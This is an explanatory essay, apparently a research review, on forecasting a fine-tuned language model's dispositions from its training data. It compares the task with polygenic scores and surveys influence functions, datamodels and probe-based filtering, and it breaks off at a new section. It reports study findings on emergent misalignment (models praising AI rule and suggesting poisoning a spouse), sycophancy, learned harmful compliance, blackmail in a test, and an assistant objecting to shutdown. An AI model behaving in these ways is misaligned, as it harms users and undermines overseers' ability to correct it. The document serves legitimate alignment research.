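# Limits on predicting a fine-tuned model's dispositions from its training data

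## What is being predicted, and why polygenic scores are a useful comparison

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Companies use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, and to adapt an assistant to a particular job, such as writing code. The model usually gets better at what the dataset demonstrates. Its behaviour can also shift in situations the dataset doesn't cover, and developers often discover this only when they test the finished model. Several research groups are now trying to predict these shifts from the data before training.

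Since about 2005, human geneticists have worked on the similar problem of predicting a person's height or risk of a disease from thousands of small differences in DNA. They use polygenic scores, which work to a degree and fail in ways that geneticists now understand well. Those failures are worth checking for when predicting a model's dispositions from its training data.

### Fine-tuning and dispositions

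A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Fine-tuning follows and takes several forms. In supervised fine-tuning, each prompt in the dataset has an example answer, and training adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable. In preference training, each prompt has a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. A single pair carries little information, but the research institute Ai2 explained in September 2026 that the choices across hundreds of thousands of pairs add up to a signal about which behaviours to strengthen and which to suppress. Reinforcement learning uses no example answers. It scores the answers the model produces and rewards the model accordingly.

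The open model OLMo 3 went through all of these in turn, so researchers can see what each stage did. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked how often the 7-billion-parameter version agreed with users sycophantically. The rate more than doubled after preference training and stayed elevated through reinforcement learning. Nearly half of the 260,000 preference pairs followed a simple rule in which a large model wrote the preferred answer and a very small model wrote the rejected one. Training on those pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on pairs judged by a GPT model, even though the rule has nothing to do with agreeing with users.

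Many experiments use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on with a simpler structure. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) notes that this constraint might limit how far a learned trait spreads.

The thing to predict is a disposition: how often a model shows a given behaviour over a stated set of prompts. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, make this exact. They describe a behaviour by a written rubric and a set of prompts, most of which do not mention it. The fine-tuned model answers the prompts, and a second language model gives each answer a score between 0 and 1 for how clearly it shows the behaviour. Then

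rate of the behaviour = average score over all prompts and sampled answers

Researchers run the same test on the base model, the model before this fine-tuning, because it may sometimes show the behaviour already. Ye and colleagues attribute a behaviour to a dataset only if the fine-tuned model's rate is above the 95% confidence interval around the base model's rate.

A disposition in this sense has a numerical value only for a given set of prompts and judge. Changing either changes the value, sometimes by a large amount.

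### Two datasets with unexpected effects

In February 2025, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. Nothing in the data marked the code as unsafe. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also said, in reply to unrelated questions, that AIs should rule the world, and it advised a user who had had enough of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that 20% of the model's answers were clearly misaligned on a selection of questions and 5.9% on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers.

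Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect and also found it after fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers caused it too, but good advice on the same subjects did not. Wang and colleagues scored models on 44 prompts with a stricter judge than the original one. Their rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the stricter judge did not count answers that merely expressed a wish for more power.

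Some evidence suggests that even a careful reader would mispredict broad misalignment by taking the training data at face value. In the OpenAI experiments, subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice, though part of that gap may exist because the judge set absurd answers aside as incoherent. A control from the original study provides stronger evidence. When Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the two datasets have nearly identical text and differ only in implied intent.

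Emergent misalignment is real but uneven. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families and sizes, even with the smallest possible low-rank adapters, but notes that its cause is still disputed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that it was broad but varied from one test question to the next. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. Its experiments did produce misalignment from narrow data, but the results varied widely with seemingly minor properties of the training set. A handful of well-behaved examples appeared to remove the misalignment almost at once, but most of that effect came from a difference in answer length. Wang and colleagues found that with more realistic data, written by people, broad misalignment appeared only where the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original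 model was already slightly misaligned.

The other case involves no bad behaviour. In December 2025 Betley and colleagues described a dataset in which a user asks for the name of a bird and the assistant gives one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that nobody uses any more. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as GPT-4.1 taking on a broad nineteenth-century persona after this training. When a user asks what year it is, such a model may answer as if it lived in that century. The effect was much weaker in models with downloadable weights, and it varied with the seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run. A reviewer checking the dataset for harmful content would find none.

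Both datasets were built for research, but Ye and colleagues also cite a commercial case, in which a dataset for teaching business skills to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 turned out, after the model's release, to have made it more dishonest.

### Causes, removals and forecasts

Someone who wants to connect training data with behaviour may be asking any of three questions, and a good answer to one can be a poor answer to another.

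The most common task is training data attribution, which starts with a finished model, its dataset and a specific behaviour that somebody has already observed, and tries to find the examples that caused it. For example, Ai2 describes a case in which preference training had made OLMo more willing to comply with harmful requests. The interpretability company Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred answer went along with a harmful request and the rejected answer discouraged it.

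A developer who plans to fix the problem needs to know how the model's behaviour would change if some of those examples were removed. This is a prediction about a model nobody has trained yet. Influence functions are meant to help with this by estimating from gradients how behaviour would change if an example counted for less. The direct check is a retraining test, which means removing the examples, training again and measuring the behaviour. Removing examples that helped cause a behaviour may not end it. Suppose a thousand examples all teach a habit and a hundred would be enough. Each of the thousand contributed, but deleting any five hundred of them would change almost nothing.

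Something like this seems to happen in practice. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied two odd traits of a Gemini model: confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. They found small sets of prompts that could be dropped from the training data without removing the traits, but keeping those prompts and having a different model write the answers did remove them. One reading is that the rest of the data also carried the traits and the new answers actively counteracted them. Engels and Nanda say they still do not know which examples or features of the data are responsible.

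Forecasting the effect of a dataset before training on it is harder still, because there is no trained model to inspect and no behaviour to explain. In *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the forecaster receives a model, a dataset and a failure mode such as deception, and states the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will significantly increase the failure. The paper measures each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions, sampling 20 answers to each, and counts an increase as significant only if it exceeds the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.

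That formulation still only works if somebody has thought of the failure mode, and developers often haven't. For example, Goodfire's method flagged a change that no test suite would have checked for: preference training would make OLMo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

A developer who could perfectly predict the effect of removing any examples from an existing dataset would know how the model would behave after training on any part of it. This would help them forecast the effect of a new dataset only if the new examples resembled the old ones in some way that affects the model's behavior.

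### How a polygenic score works

Any two people have the same DNA at the vast majority of positions. Geneticists call a place where people's DNA differs a variant, and the most common kind is a difference in a single letter. Usually only two versions of that letter exist in the population. Everyone inherits one from each parent, so a person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of a given version. A list of these counts is a convenient numerical summary of a genome.

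A few diseases, such as Huntington's, come from a single gene, but most human traits have more complex origins. Jonathan Pritchard's textbook chapter *A genome owner's guide to phenotypic variation* (2026) gives schizophrenia as a typical case: researchers have identified more than 200 regions of the genome that affect risk, and project that more than 10,000 variants contribute. Pritchard told Quanta Magazine in *Theory Suggests That All Genes Affect Every Complex Trait* that the signal for height comes from almost the whole genome.

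To find these effects, geneticists run a genome-wide association study. They collect DNA and trait measurements from a very large number of people, sometimes more than a million, and test the variants one at a time. For a trait like height, the test for variant *j* amounts to fitting a straight line,

height of person *i* = constant + β<sub>*j*</sub> × (copies of variant *j* in person *i*) + remainder

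The slope β<sub>*j*</sub> is the estimated effect in centimetres per copy, and it is nearly always tiny. It is only an association, meaning that people are on average that much taller for each extra copy, for whatever reason.

The polygenic score of a person adds everything up:

score of person *i* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> β<sub>*j*</sub> × (copies of variant *j* in person *i*)

Suppose three variants have effects of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 centimetres per copy, and someone carries 2, 1 and 0 copies. The score is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.4 centimetres. Geneticists calculate real scores the same way, using up to millions of variants. They do this for people who were not in the study that supplied the effects, because otherwise the score would partly reproduce the data it was built from.

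How good is such a score? The usual measure is the variance explained, or R². Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, a measure of how much people differ, and

R² = 1 − (variance left over after prediction from the score) / (total variance of the trait)

R² ranges from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. In *Social-Science Genomics*, Benjamin, Cesarini and colleagues (2024) put the attainable R² for people of European genetic ancestry at about 0.45 for height, 0.15 for years of education and 0.05 for self-rated health.

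The target for these numbers is heritability, the fraction of a trait's variance within some population that is due to genetic differences. A score that captured every genetic effect exactly, and nothing else, would have an R² equal to the heritability. Existing scores usually fall well short. *Nurture might be nature* describes an earlier score for education that explained 12% of the variance, compared with a heritability of 40% estimated from twin studies. Geneticists call this gap "missing heritability".

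The words "within some population" matter because how well genomes predict a trait depends on which individuals are compared. Pritchard's dog sat through an entire class of his online genetics lectures and apparently understood very little, which was predictable from its genome. But his students know more genetics than other Stanford students because of their environment, since they took the course.

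### Matching the two problems

The terms line up as follows, with the insecure-code experiment as the example.

| Human genetics | Fine-tuning | In the insecure-code experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | Training example | One coding request with its vulnerable answer |
| Genome | Dataset | All 6,000 requests and answers |
| Person | Training run | One fine-tuning of GPT-4o, with one seed |
| Trait | Disposition | Share of misaligned answers over a fixed set of questions |
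| Population | Base model plus recipe | GPT-4o and the training settings |

The recipe includes how many times training passes over the data, how large each adjustment is, and whether training changes all the weights or only an adapter.

The comparison is inexact in several ways, and the biggest difference is how much control the researcher has. Geneticists have to study people as they are, whereas a developer working with a small model can delete half a dataset, reword the rest, and repeat the run with ten different seeds within a week. Developers can therefore run experiments to answer questions that geneticists can approach only through sophisticated statistics. Two runs on the same data with different seeds are the nearest thing to identical twins, and a developer can produce as many as the budget allows.

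This gives heritability a counterpart that is simple to define. Fix a base model, a recipe and a collection of datasets, and train on each dataset several times. Then

share due to data = (variance between the datasets' average dispositions) / (variance of the disposition over all runs)

With enough runs to estimate each average precisely, no forecast based on the dataset alone can have a higher R² than this share. Like heritability, this share depends on what is in the collection, and adding a few very different datasets raises it.

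The developer is worse off in another respect, because training examples have no equivalent of a genome's fixed positions. The same genetic variants recur at the same positions in millions of people, so researchers have already estimated the effects of almost all the variants in a newborn's genome. An untried dataset may share no rows with any earlier one. In that case, the developer has no estimated effects to add up until someone decides which features of the old and new examples count as the same.

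Polygenic scores have five known weaknesses that could plausibly recur when the object of prediction is a model:

- Weak forecasts for single cases. A score can track a trait closely across a large group and still leave a wide range of outcomes open for one person. A developer about to start one training run is in the position of that person.
- Chance. Pritchard reports that when one identical twin has schizophrenia, the other has it in 44% of cases. That is some 52 times the rate in the general population, and still less than half, with virtually the same genome.
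- Poor portability. Scores built in one population often lose much of their accuracy in people of another ancestry, as Benjamin and colleagues note. The corresponding move is from one base model or recipe to another.
- Effects that do not add. The score is a sum, so it goes wrong wherever the effect of one variant depends on which others are present. The security-course version of the insecure code is a reason to worry about this in datasets, since there a change of framing altered what the same code taught.
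- Confounding. Parents pass on circumstances along with genes, so a variant can go together with more schooling without doing anything to cause it. A training example may likewise owe its apparent effect to something that merely accompanies it, such as its length or the model that wrote it.

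## How influence functions and datamodels estimate the effect of training examples

The effect of a training example is how much the model's behaviour would change if the developer left that example out. It corresponds to the effect of a single variant in a polygenic score. Retraining without each example would measure these effects directly, but a dataset of 6,000 examples would take 6,000 extra training runs, and most of the changes would be too small to tell from ordinary variation between runs. Researchers therefore estimate the effects. Influence functions use the gradients of a trained model, while datamodels use regression over many training runs, much as a genetic association study uses regression over many people.

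### Deriving the influence function

Frank Hampel introduced the influence function in robust statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to deep learning in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) scaled it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

*θ* denotes the model's parameters, which for a language model are its weights. *L*(*z*, *θ*) is the loss on training example *z*, which is high when the model fits the example badly. *J*(*θ*) is the average loss over all *N* training examples, and *θ*<sub>0</sub> is the set of parameter values that minimizes this average.

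Start by giving one example slightly less weight. The quantity to minimise becomes

*J*(*θ*) − ε × *L*(*z*, *θ*)

When ε = 0, this is the original average. Each example has a weight of 1/*N* in that average, so setting ε to 1/*N* removes *z*. The best parameters depend on ε and are written *θ*(ε).

At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction. If ∇ stands for the gradient, which is the list of slopes with respect to each parameter, then

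∇*J*(*θ*(ε)) − ε × ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*(ε)) = 0

The third step uses the implicit function theorem, a result from calculus about equations that define one quantity in terms of another. Let *H* be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *J* at *θ*<sub>0</sub>. If *H* is invertible, the theorem guarantees that *θ*(ε) changes smoothly with ε near zero. Differentiating the equation above with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives the rate of change:

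*H* × d*θ*/dε − ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*<sub>0</sub>) = 0, so d*θ*/dε = *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*<sub>0</sub>)

Finally, let *f*(*θ*) be the behaviour of interest, expressed as a single number. The chain rule turns the change in parameters into a change in *f*, and multiplying by 1/*N* extends it to full removal:

predicted change in *f* = (1/*N*) × ∇*f*(*θ*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*<sub>0</sub>)

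The formula is easiest to read from right to left, starting with the example gradient ∇*L*, which is the direction in which the loss on *z* rises fastest. Training on *z* keeps the parameters from moving in that direction, and removing *z* lets the other examples move them that way. If the model already fits *z* perfectly, the gradient is close to zero and so is the predicted effect.

The inverse Hessian converts this push into a change in the parameters. The Hessian describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The parameters hardly move in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving would quickly raise the loss on the remaining examples, but a small push moves them far in flat directions.

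The behaviour gradient ∇*f* then picks out the part of the movement that affects the behaviour. An example can shift the parameters a lot without changing how often the model flatters its users, if flattery doesn't depend on the parameters that moved.

The product ∇*f*<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> is the same for every training example, so a researcher can do this compute-intensive calculation once and then multiply the result by each example's gradient. Grosse and colleagues count this among the main advantages of influence functions over retraining.

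### A toy case

Suppose a model with one parameter, *θ*, estimates the mean of the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12 by minimizing squared loss, (*θ* − *x*)². The best estimate is 6. What happens if we remove the 12?

The behaviour is the estimate itself, so its gradient is 1. The average loss has a second derivative of 2, so the inverse Hessian is 1/2. The gradient of the loss on the 12 is 2 × (6 − 12) = −12. Therefore

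predicted change = (1/4) × 1 × (1/2) × (−12) = −1.5

The influence function predicts that the estimate will move from 6 to 4.5. Retraining on 2, 4 and 6 gives exactly 4.

The gap of 0.5 is the first-order error. If the 12 has weight *w* and the other numbers have weight 1, the exact estimate is (12 + 12*w*)/(3 + *w*). Its slope is 1.5 when *w* is 1 but rises to 2.67 as *w* falls to 0. The influence function gives a straight-line approximation that keeps the slope fixed at 1.5. Halving the weight of the 12 instead of removing it would leave a much smaller error, with a prediction of 5.25 and a true value of 5.14.

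In this model, the predicted change is always (*N* − 1)/*N* of the true change. The prediction is three quarters of the true change with four examples and almost equal to it with 6,000. The error becomes serious again when a developer removes many examples at once.

### What the formula estimates in a deep network

The toy model has one minimum, and training reaches it. In a deep network, many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, and developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the Hessian is then singular or has negative curvature in some directions, which leaves the formula undefined.

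Researchers get around this problem with two changes. They replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights and never has negative curvature. They also add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. The calculation now always produces a number, but these changes raise the question of what that number estimates.

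Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the difference between this number and the result of retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from the original initial weights, whereas the formula describes a change that starts from the trained ones.
- Damping keeps the new weights artificially close to the old ones.
- If training stopped early, running it for longer would change the model even with no example removed.
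- The formula follows a straight line, as in the toy case.
- Software solves the matrix equation only approximately.

The first three parts accounted for most of the difference in all the neural networks tested, from small image classifiers to a two-layer transformer. For logistic regression, which has a single minimum, all five parts were small and the influence estimates matched the results of retraining.

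The modified formula approximates well a quantity that Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes the model that results from raising the trained model's loss on one example, with penalties for changing its outputs on the training data and for moving its weights. In one experiment, they removed single images of handwritten digits from the training set of a small network and recorded the change in loss on test images. The influence estimates had a rank correlation of 0.01 with the results of actual retraining, 0.35 with those of retraining that continued from the trained weights, and 0.99 with those of the response function. For ResNet-20, a larger network, the correlations were −0.06, 0.09 and 0.76.

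Bae and colleagues argue that this is often good enough, and sometimes better than retraining. For example, someone looking for mislabelled images wants to know how one image affected the model, and the side effects of extra training obscure that. The argument is weaker for a developer who plans to delete some data and retrain, because people will use the retrained model, side effects included. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations of a network during training, and they leave open how well the response function captures the training effects they ultimately care about.

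This matters when reading later work because some papers now test their estimates against the response function. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) does so for groups of examples. A high score on such a test shows that the approximation is accurate, but it is weak evidence of how a newly trained model would behave. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describes the original formula as performing poorly in practice.

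### Cheaper versions and an exact one

The Gauss–Newton matrix has one row and one column for every weight, so for a language model it is too large to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues approximated it with a method called EK-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers. Within each layer, EK-FAC treats the incoming signals as independent of the gradients that flow back, which lets it replace the layer's matrix with two much smaller ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and so a million weights, the full matrix would have a trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have a million each. EK-FAC then corrects the estimated curvature along each direction the smaller matrices define. Grosse and colleagues applied it only to some of the layers.

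One influence-function study examined an answer in which an assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For a 52-billion-parameter model, they shared the answer's theme. The top passage came from a novel in which the computer Hal is about to lose its crew, and another described a man close to death in a desert. Influence was usually spread over many passages, which resembles the pattern for human traits. However, the answer came from a fine-tuned model, and the calculations covered only the pretrained one.

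Gradient similarity is much simpler because it leaves out the curvature and multiplies the behaviour gradient directly by the example gradient. TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up these products at several checkpoints saved during training. Without curvature, the method treats directions in which the weights move freely the same as directions in which the rest of the data constrains them, and examples with unusually large gradients can dominate the ranking. Later versions often compare only the directions of the gradients, not their lengths.

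TRAK randomly projects each example's gradient onto far fewer dimensions and treats the network as a linear function of these compressed gradients. It averages over several trained models to reduce noise. The projection makes TRAK faster but loses some detail, and the linear approximation may be wrong.

All these methods use a finished model, or a few snapshots of it, and don't account for the steps that produced it. Each training step updates the parameters left by the previous one, so a small change in an example's weight at step 10 alters every later step. Unrolled differentiation traces this chain of changes to the end of training. Earlier versions approximated parts of the chain to save computation.

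*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the influence function exactly by working backwards from the last training step to the first. At each step, it calculates how the weight of each example in the batch affected the model's next state and, through later states, the final measurement. Adding up each example's contributions across all steps gives the influence function. Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so the algorithm stores a few and recomputes the rest.

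MAGIC has three limitations. One calculation takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model, and each quantity to be explained needs a separate calculation. Training also has to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the data weights have proportionate effects. Many standard recipes fail this condition and need changes, though starting from a model already trained for a few hundred steps was often enough. Finally, Ilyas and Engstrom fix all the random choices of the run, so the method describes what would have happened to one particular model. A new seed would bring back some of the variation they excluded.

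An exact slope is still a slope. In the toy case MAGIC would also predict 4.5.

### Datamodels

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues took a different approach when they introduced datamodels in 2022. Their method needs no gradients and treats training as a black box:

1. Choose a random subset of the training examples, for instance half of them.
2. Train a model on the subset and measure its behaviour.
3. Repeat this for many subsets.
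4. Fit a regression that predicts the measurement from which examples were included.

In its usual linear form the regression is

measurement in run *r* = constant + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> τ<sub>*i*</sub> × (1 if run *r* included example *i*, otherwise 0) + remainder

The coefficient τ<sub>*i*</sub> is the estimated effect of including example *i*. The forecast for training on a new subset is the sum of its members' coefficients.

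Datamodels closely resemble polygenic scores in genetics. Whether a training example is included, coded as 0 or 1, corresponds to the number of copies of a variant, and the sum of the included examples' coefficients corresponds to the polygenic score. An association study normally tests variants one at a time, while a datamodel fits all the examples together, but both estimate effects by comparing many cases, either people with different variants or models trained on different examples. Influence functions have no counterpart in genetics, because we can't differentiate a trait such as height with respect to a gene.

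Datamodels have a large advantage over genetic association studies, where an association between a variant and a trait can reflect upbringing, ancestry or neighbouring variants inherited with it. In a datamodel, each example is included in training runs at random. Runs with and without it are therefore alike on average in everything else, so the average difference in their results is an effect of the example. This protects against confounding between examples, but it doesn't show which property of an example matters, because its content, length and style are added together.

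The four numbers in the toy case form six pairs, each half the size of the full set. The three pairs that include the 12 have means of 7, 8 and 9, and the three without it have means of 3, 4 and 5. Including the 12 raises the average result from 4 to 8, an effect of 4, but removing it from the full set lowers the mean by only 2. The effects differ because each number counts for more in a pair, and because another number takes the 12's place when it is left out. Both are correct, but they describe different changes to the data. A datamodel built from half-sized sets may therefore give the wrong size for the effect of deleting 1% of a dataset.

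Researchers can fit a datamodel to any measurement, including a judge's score over hundreds of prompts, but detecting a small effect takes many training runs. Suppose a disposition varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and one example shifts it by 0.1 points. If half of the runs include the example, the standard error of its estimated effect is 4 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of runs. The effect would be twice its standard error only after about 6,400 runs. The same runs can be used to estimate the effect of every example in the dataset, but the datamodel has no coefficient for an example outside the dataset and so can't estimate its effect.

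### Predicting the loss on a test item

Researchers usually compare these methods by their linear datamodeling score. To calculate it, they take many random subsets of the training data, often with 1% or 5% of the examples missing, and train a model on each one. For every subset they record the actual output of the new model and the output that the method predicts. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists:

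linear datamodeling score = rank correlation (predicted outputs, actual outputs) over the random subsets

A score of 1 means the method put all the subsets in the right order, and 0 means it did no better than guessing. Because only the order counts, a method can score well with predictions that are far too large or too small. The score also covers only random removals, which usually change the model very little, while developers are more likely to remove examples of a particular kind.

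In their tests, Ilyas and Engstrom always predicted the loss on a test item. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the earlier methods about 0.25. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on instruction data and predicted its loss on multiple-choice questions. MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing, and their predictions had the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC's accuracy fell as more data was removed, because of the same error as in the toy example.

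Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the test with 300 retrained models for each fraction of data removed. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5%. They also fine-tuned a small language model on 2,048 passages from simple stories, where MAGIC scored above 0.99 at both fractions. The effect of removing data may be closer to linear in a short fine-tuning run than in training a classifier from scratch. Their main aim was to reduce the computation needed for large numbers of test items. Using 50 backward calculations for 500 items, instead of one per item, their best method scored 0.34 on the images and 0.39 on the stories.

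These are excellent results for a narrow task. The loss on a test item depends on the probability the model assigns to one specified answer, and it changes smoothly with the weights. To measure a disposition, researchers sample answers from the model and have a judge score them. Gradient methods need a quantity they can differentiate, so researchers generally replace these scores with something simpler, such as the loss on a few example answers that show the behaviour. A method may predict this substitute perfectly and still fail to predict the disposition. Computation is less of an obstacle, since MAGIC could handle the average loss over hundreds of such answers in a single calculation.

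### Finding examples that researchers planted

A full set of retraining runs for a large language model takes a lot of compute, so many studies use easier tests. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark with three practical tasks: choosing useful training data, finding toxic examples and tracing facts to their sources.

For the toxicity task, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. Methods had to rank the unsafe examples at the top, and a perfect ranking scored 1. With Llama 3.1 8B, comparing the model's internal representations of the texts scored 0.99, while LESS, a gradient-similarity method designed for fine-tuning, scored 0.63. They then made the task more realistic by adding safe refusals of toxic requests. The representation method fell to 0.59 and LESS to 0.37, because both flagged many of the refusals as unsafe.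 WildGuard, a classifier that reads the text and does no attribution, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82.

This mistake is serious for anyone trying to control a disposition. A refusal resembles the harmful answer in subject and wording, but training on it should make the model less likely to give that answer. Deleting the refusals could therefore make the model more likely to give harmful answers.

Attribution helped little in the selection task. Llama 3 8B averaged 60.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after training on randomly chosen examples, and 60.0% after training on examples selected with LESS, which required 11 times as much computation. Gradient methods did better at tracing facts to training texts. Jiao and colleagues changed names in the training texts, such as Microsoft to Google, so that matching words was no longer enough. For Llama 3.2 1B, ranking texts by gradient similarity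 then put 58% of the relevant ones in the top 50, compared with 24% for word matching.

Most of this work measures whether a method finds examples that the researchers had already labelled, or whether the examples it selects improve a benchmark score. Neither is a measure of loss or of a disposition. One smaller experiment did concern a disposition, and found that removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most toxic and retraining made the models safer.

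### Retraining tests on dispositions

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) changes the behaviour term in the influence formula. This term is usually the loss on a test answer, which depends on the answer's exact words. *Concept Influence* replaces it with a term based on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Earlier research had found directions among these numbers that correspond to traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. The method estimates which training examples would move the activations along such a direction.

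In one example, an answer about taking revenge also mentioned identity checks, privacy laws and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions connected it with training texts about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants, while Concept Influence connected it with texts about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

For the main test, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on equal numbers of normal and flawed examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice. They then ranked the training examples, removed the highest-ranked ones and trained again. They measured the disposition by using a language model to score how "evil" or sycophantic the answers were from 0 to 100. Removing the top examples reduced the trait in every setting, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions. Training only on the top examples increased the trait. With insecure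 code, training on the full mixture produced an evil score of only about 1, and training on a selected subset raised it about tenfold.

They also tried shortcuts that skip the gradients and measure how far each training text points along the trait direction. This took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions. This approach worked well when the training data and the test questions were similar, but it sometimes failed completely when the flawed data consisted of mathematical mistakes.

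A second experiment used conversations that people had written for training assistants. Fine-tuning on all of them raised the evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 and the instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the fast shortcut ranked safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score of 67. Some of the safety improvement may come from using less data, since the evil score generally rose as the training set grew.

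In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied harmful compliance that OLMo had learned in preference training, a behavior nobody had deliberately introduced. The model complied mainly when a harmful request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, and still refused without one.

They took 150 prompts that the model refused before preference training and complied with afterwards. For each prompt, they subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the compliant answer. They averaged these differences to get a direction that represents the change in behaviour, which they call a probe. For every training pair, they then subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one, and ranked the pairs by how closely these differences aligned with the probe.

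Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked of the 378,000 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Keeping those pairs but swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced it by 78%. The evaluation used 120 requests from real users, with 100 answers to each. The probe did better than a gradient method and a language model that judged each pair's toxicity when many pairs were removed, but worse than either when only a few were. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the finished probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. However, the probe can't be built until the model has been trained, because it is derived from prompts on which that model misbehaved.

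Results for more ordinary dispositions are much weaker. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC, probes, activations and a language-model judge, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For most behaviours, this filtering worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say it less. Even when they deleted all the bold formatting from the training texts, the model used bold as often as before.

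The same methods did work when Rosser and Lee deliberately added a cause of misalignment to the training data. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and training on this mixture produced emergent misalignment. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method of choosing | Risky advice among the removed examples | Misaligned answers after retraining |
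|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0% |

Each rate comes from 800 answers, so the difference between EK-FAC and random choice is roughly the size of the sampling error. The judge that only read the examples did best and the most elaborate calculation did worst, as one would expect when the harmful examples look harmful. The result is weaker evidence about subtle examples, like those that make emergent misalignment hard to anticipate.

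Of the seven ordinary behaviours, filtering reduced only the refusal of harmful requests. This fits Goodfire's success, which also concerned refusal. Rosser and Lee suspect that fine-tuning teaches refusal, while most of the other behaviours already exist in the base model as parts of an assistant persona that almost any fine-tuning brings out. Training on coding problems alone produced many of those other behaviours. The explanation remains tentative, because their fine-tuning was a rough imitation of the full process and the resulting model gave a usable answer only about half of the time. If it is right, no small set of examples is responsible for those behaviours, and even a perfect estimate of each example's effect would show thousands of tiny effects that are nearly all alike.

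## Forecasts from the model's internal representation of the data

Most of the methods in the previous section need a trained model, and datamodels need hundreds. Before training, a developer can still run the dataset through the base model and record the activations. If the activations for the training answers point further towards flattery than those for the base model's own answers, training on the dataset will probably make the model more flattering.

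This approach also makes it possible to compare datasets that share no rows, because each layer of a given model represents any text in the same coordinates, as a list of numbers (activations) of fixed length.

### Persona vectors and the projection difference

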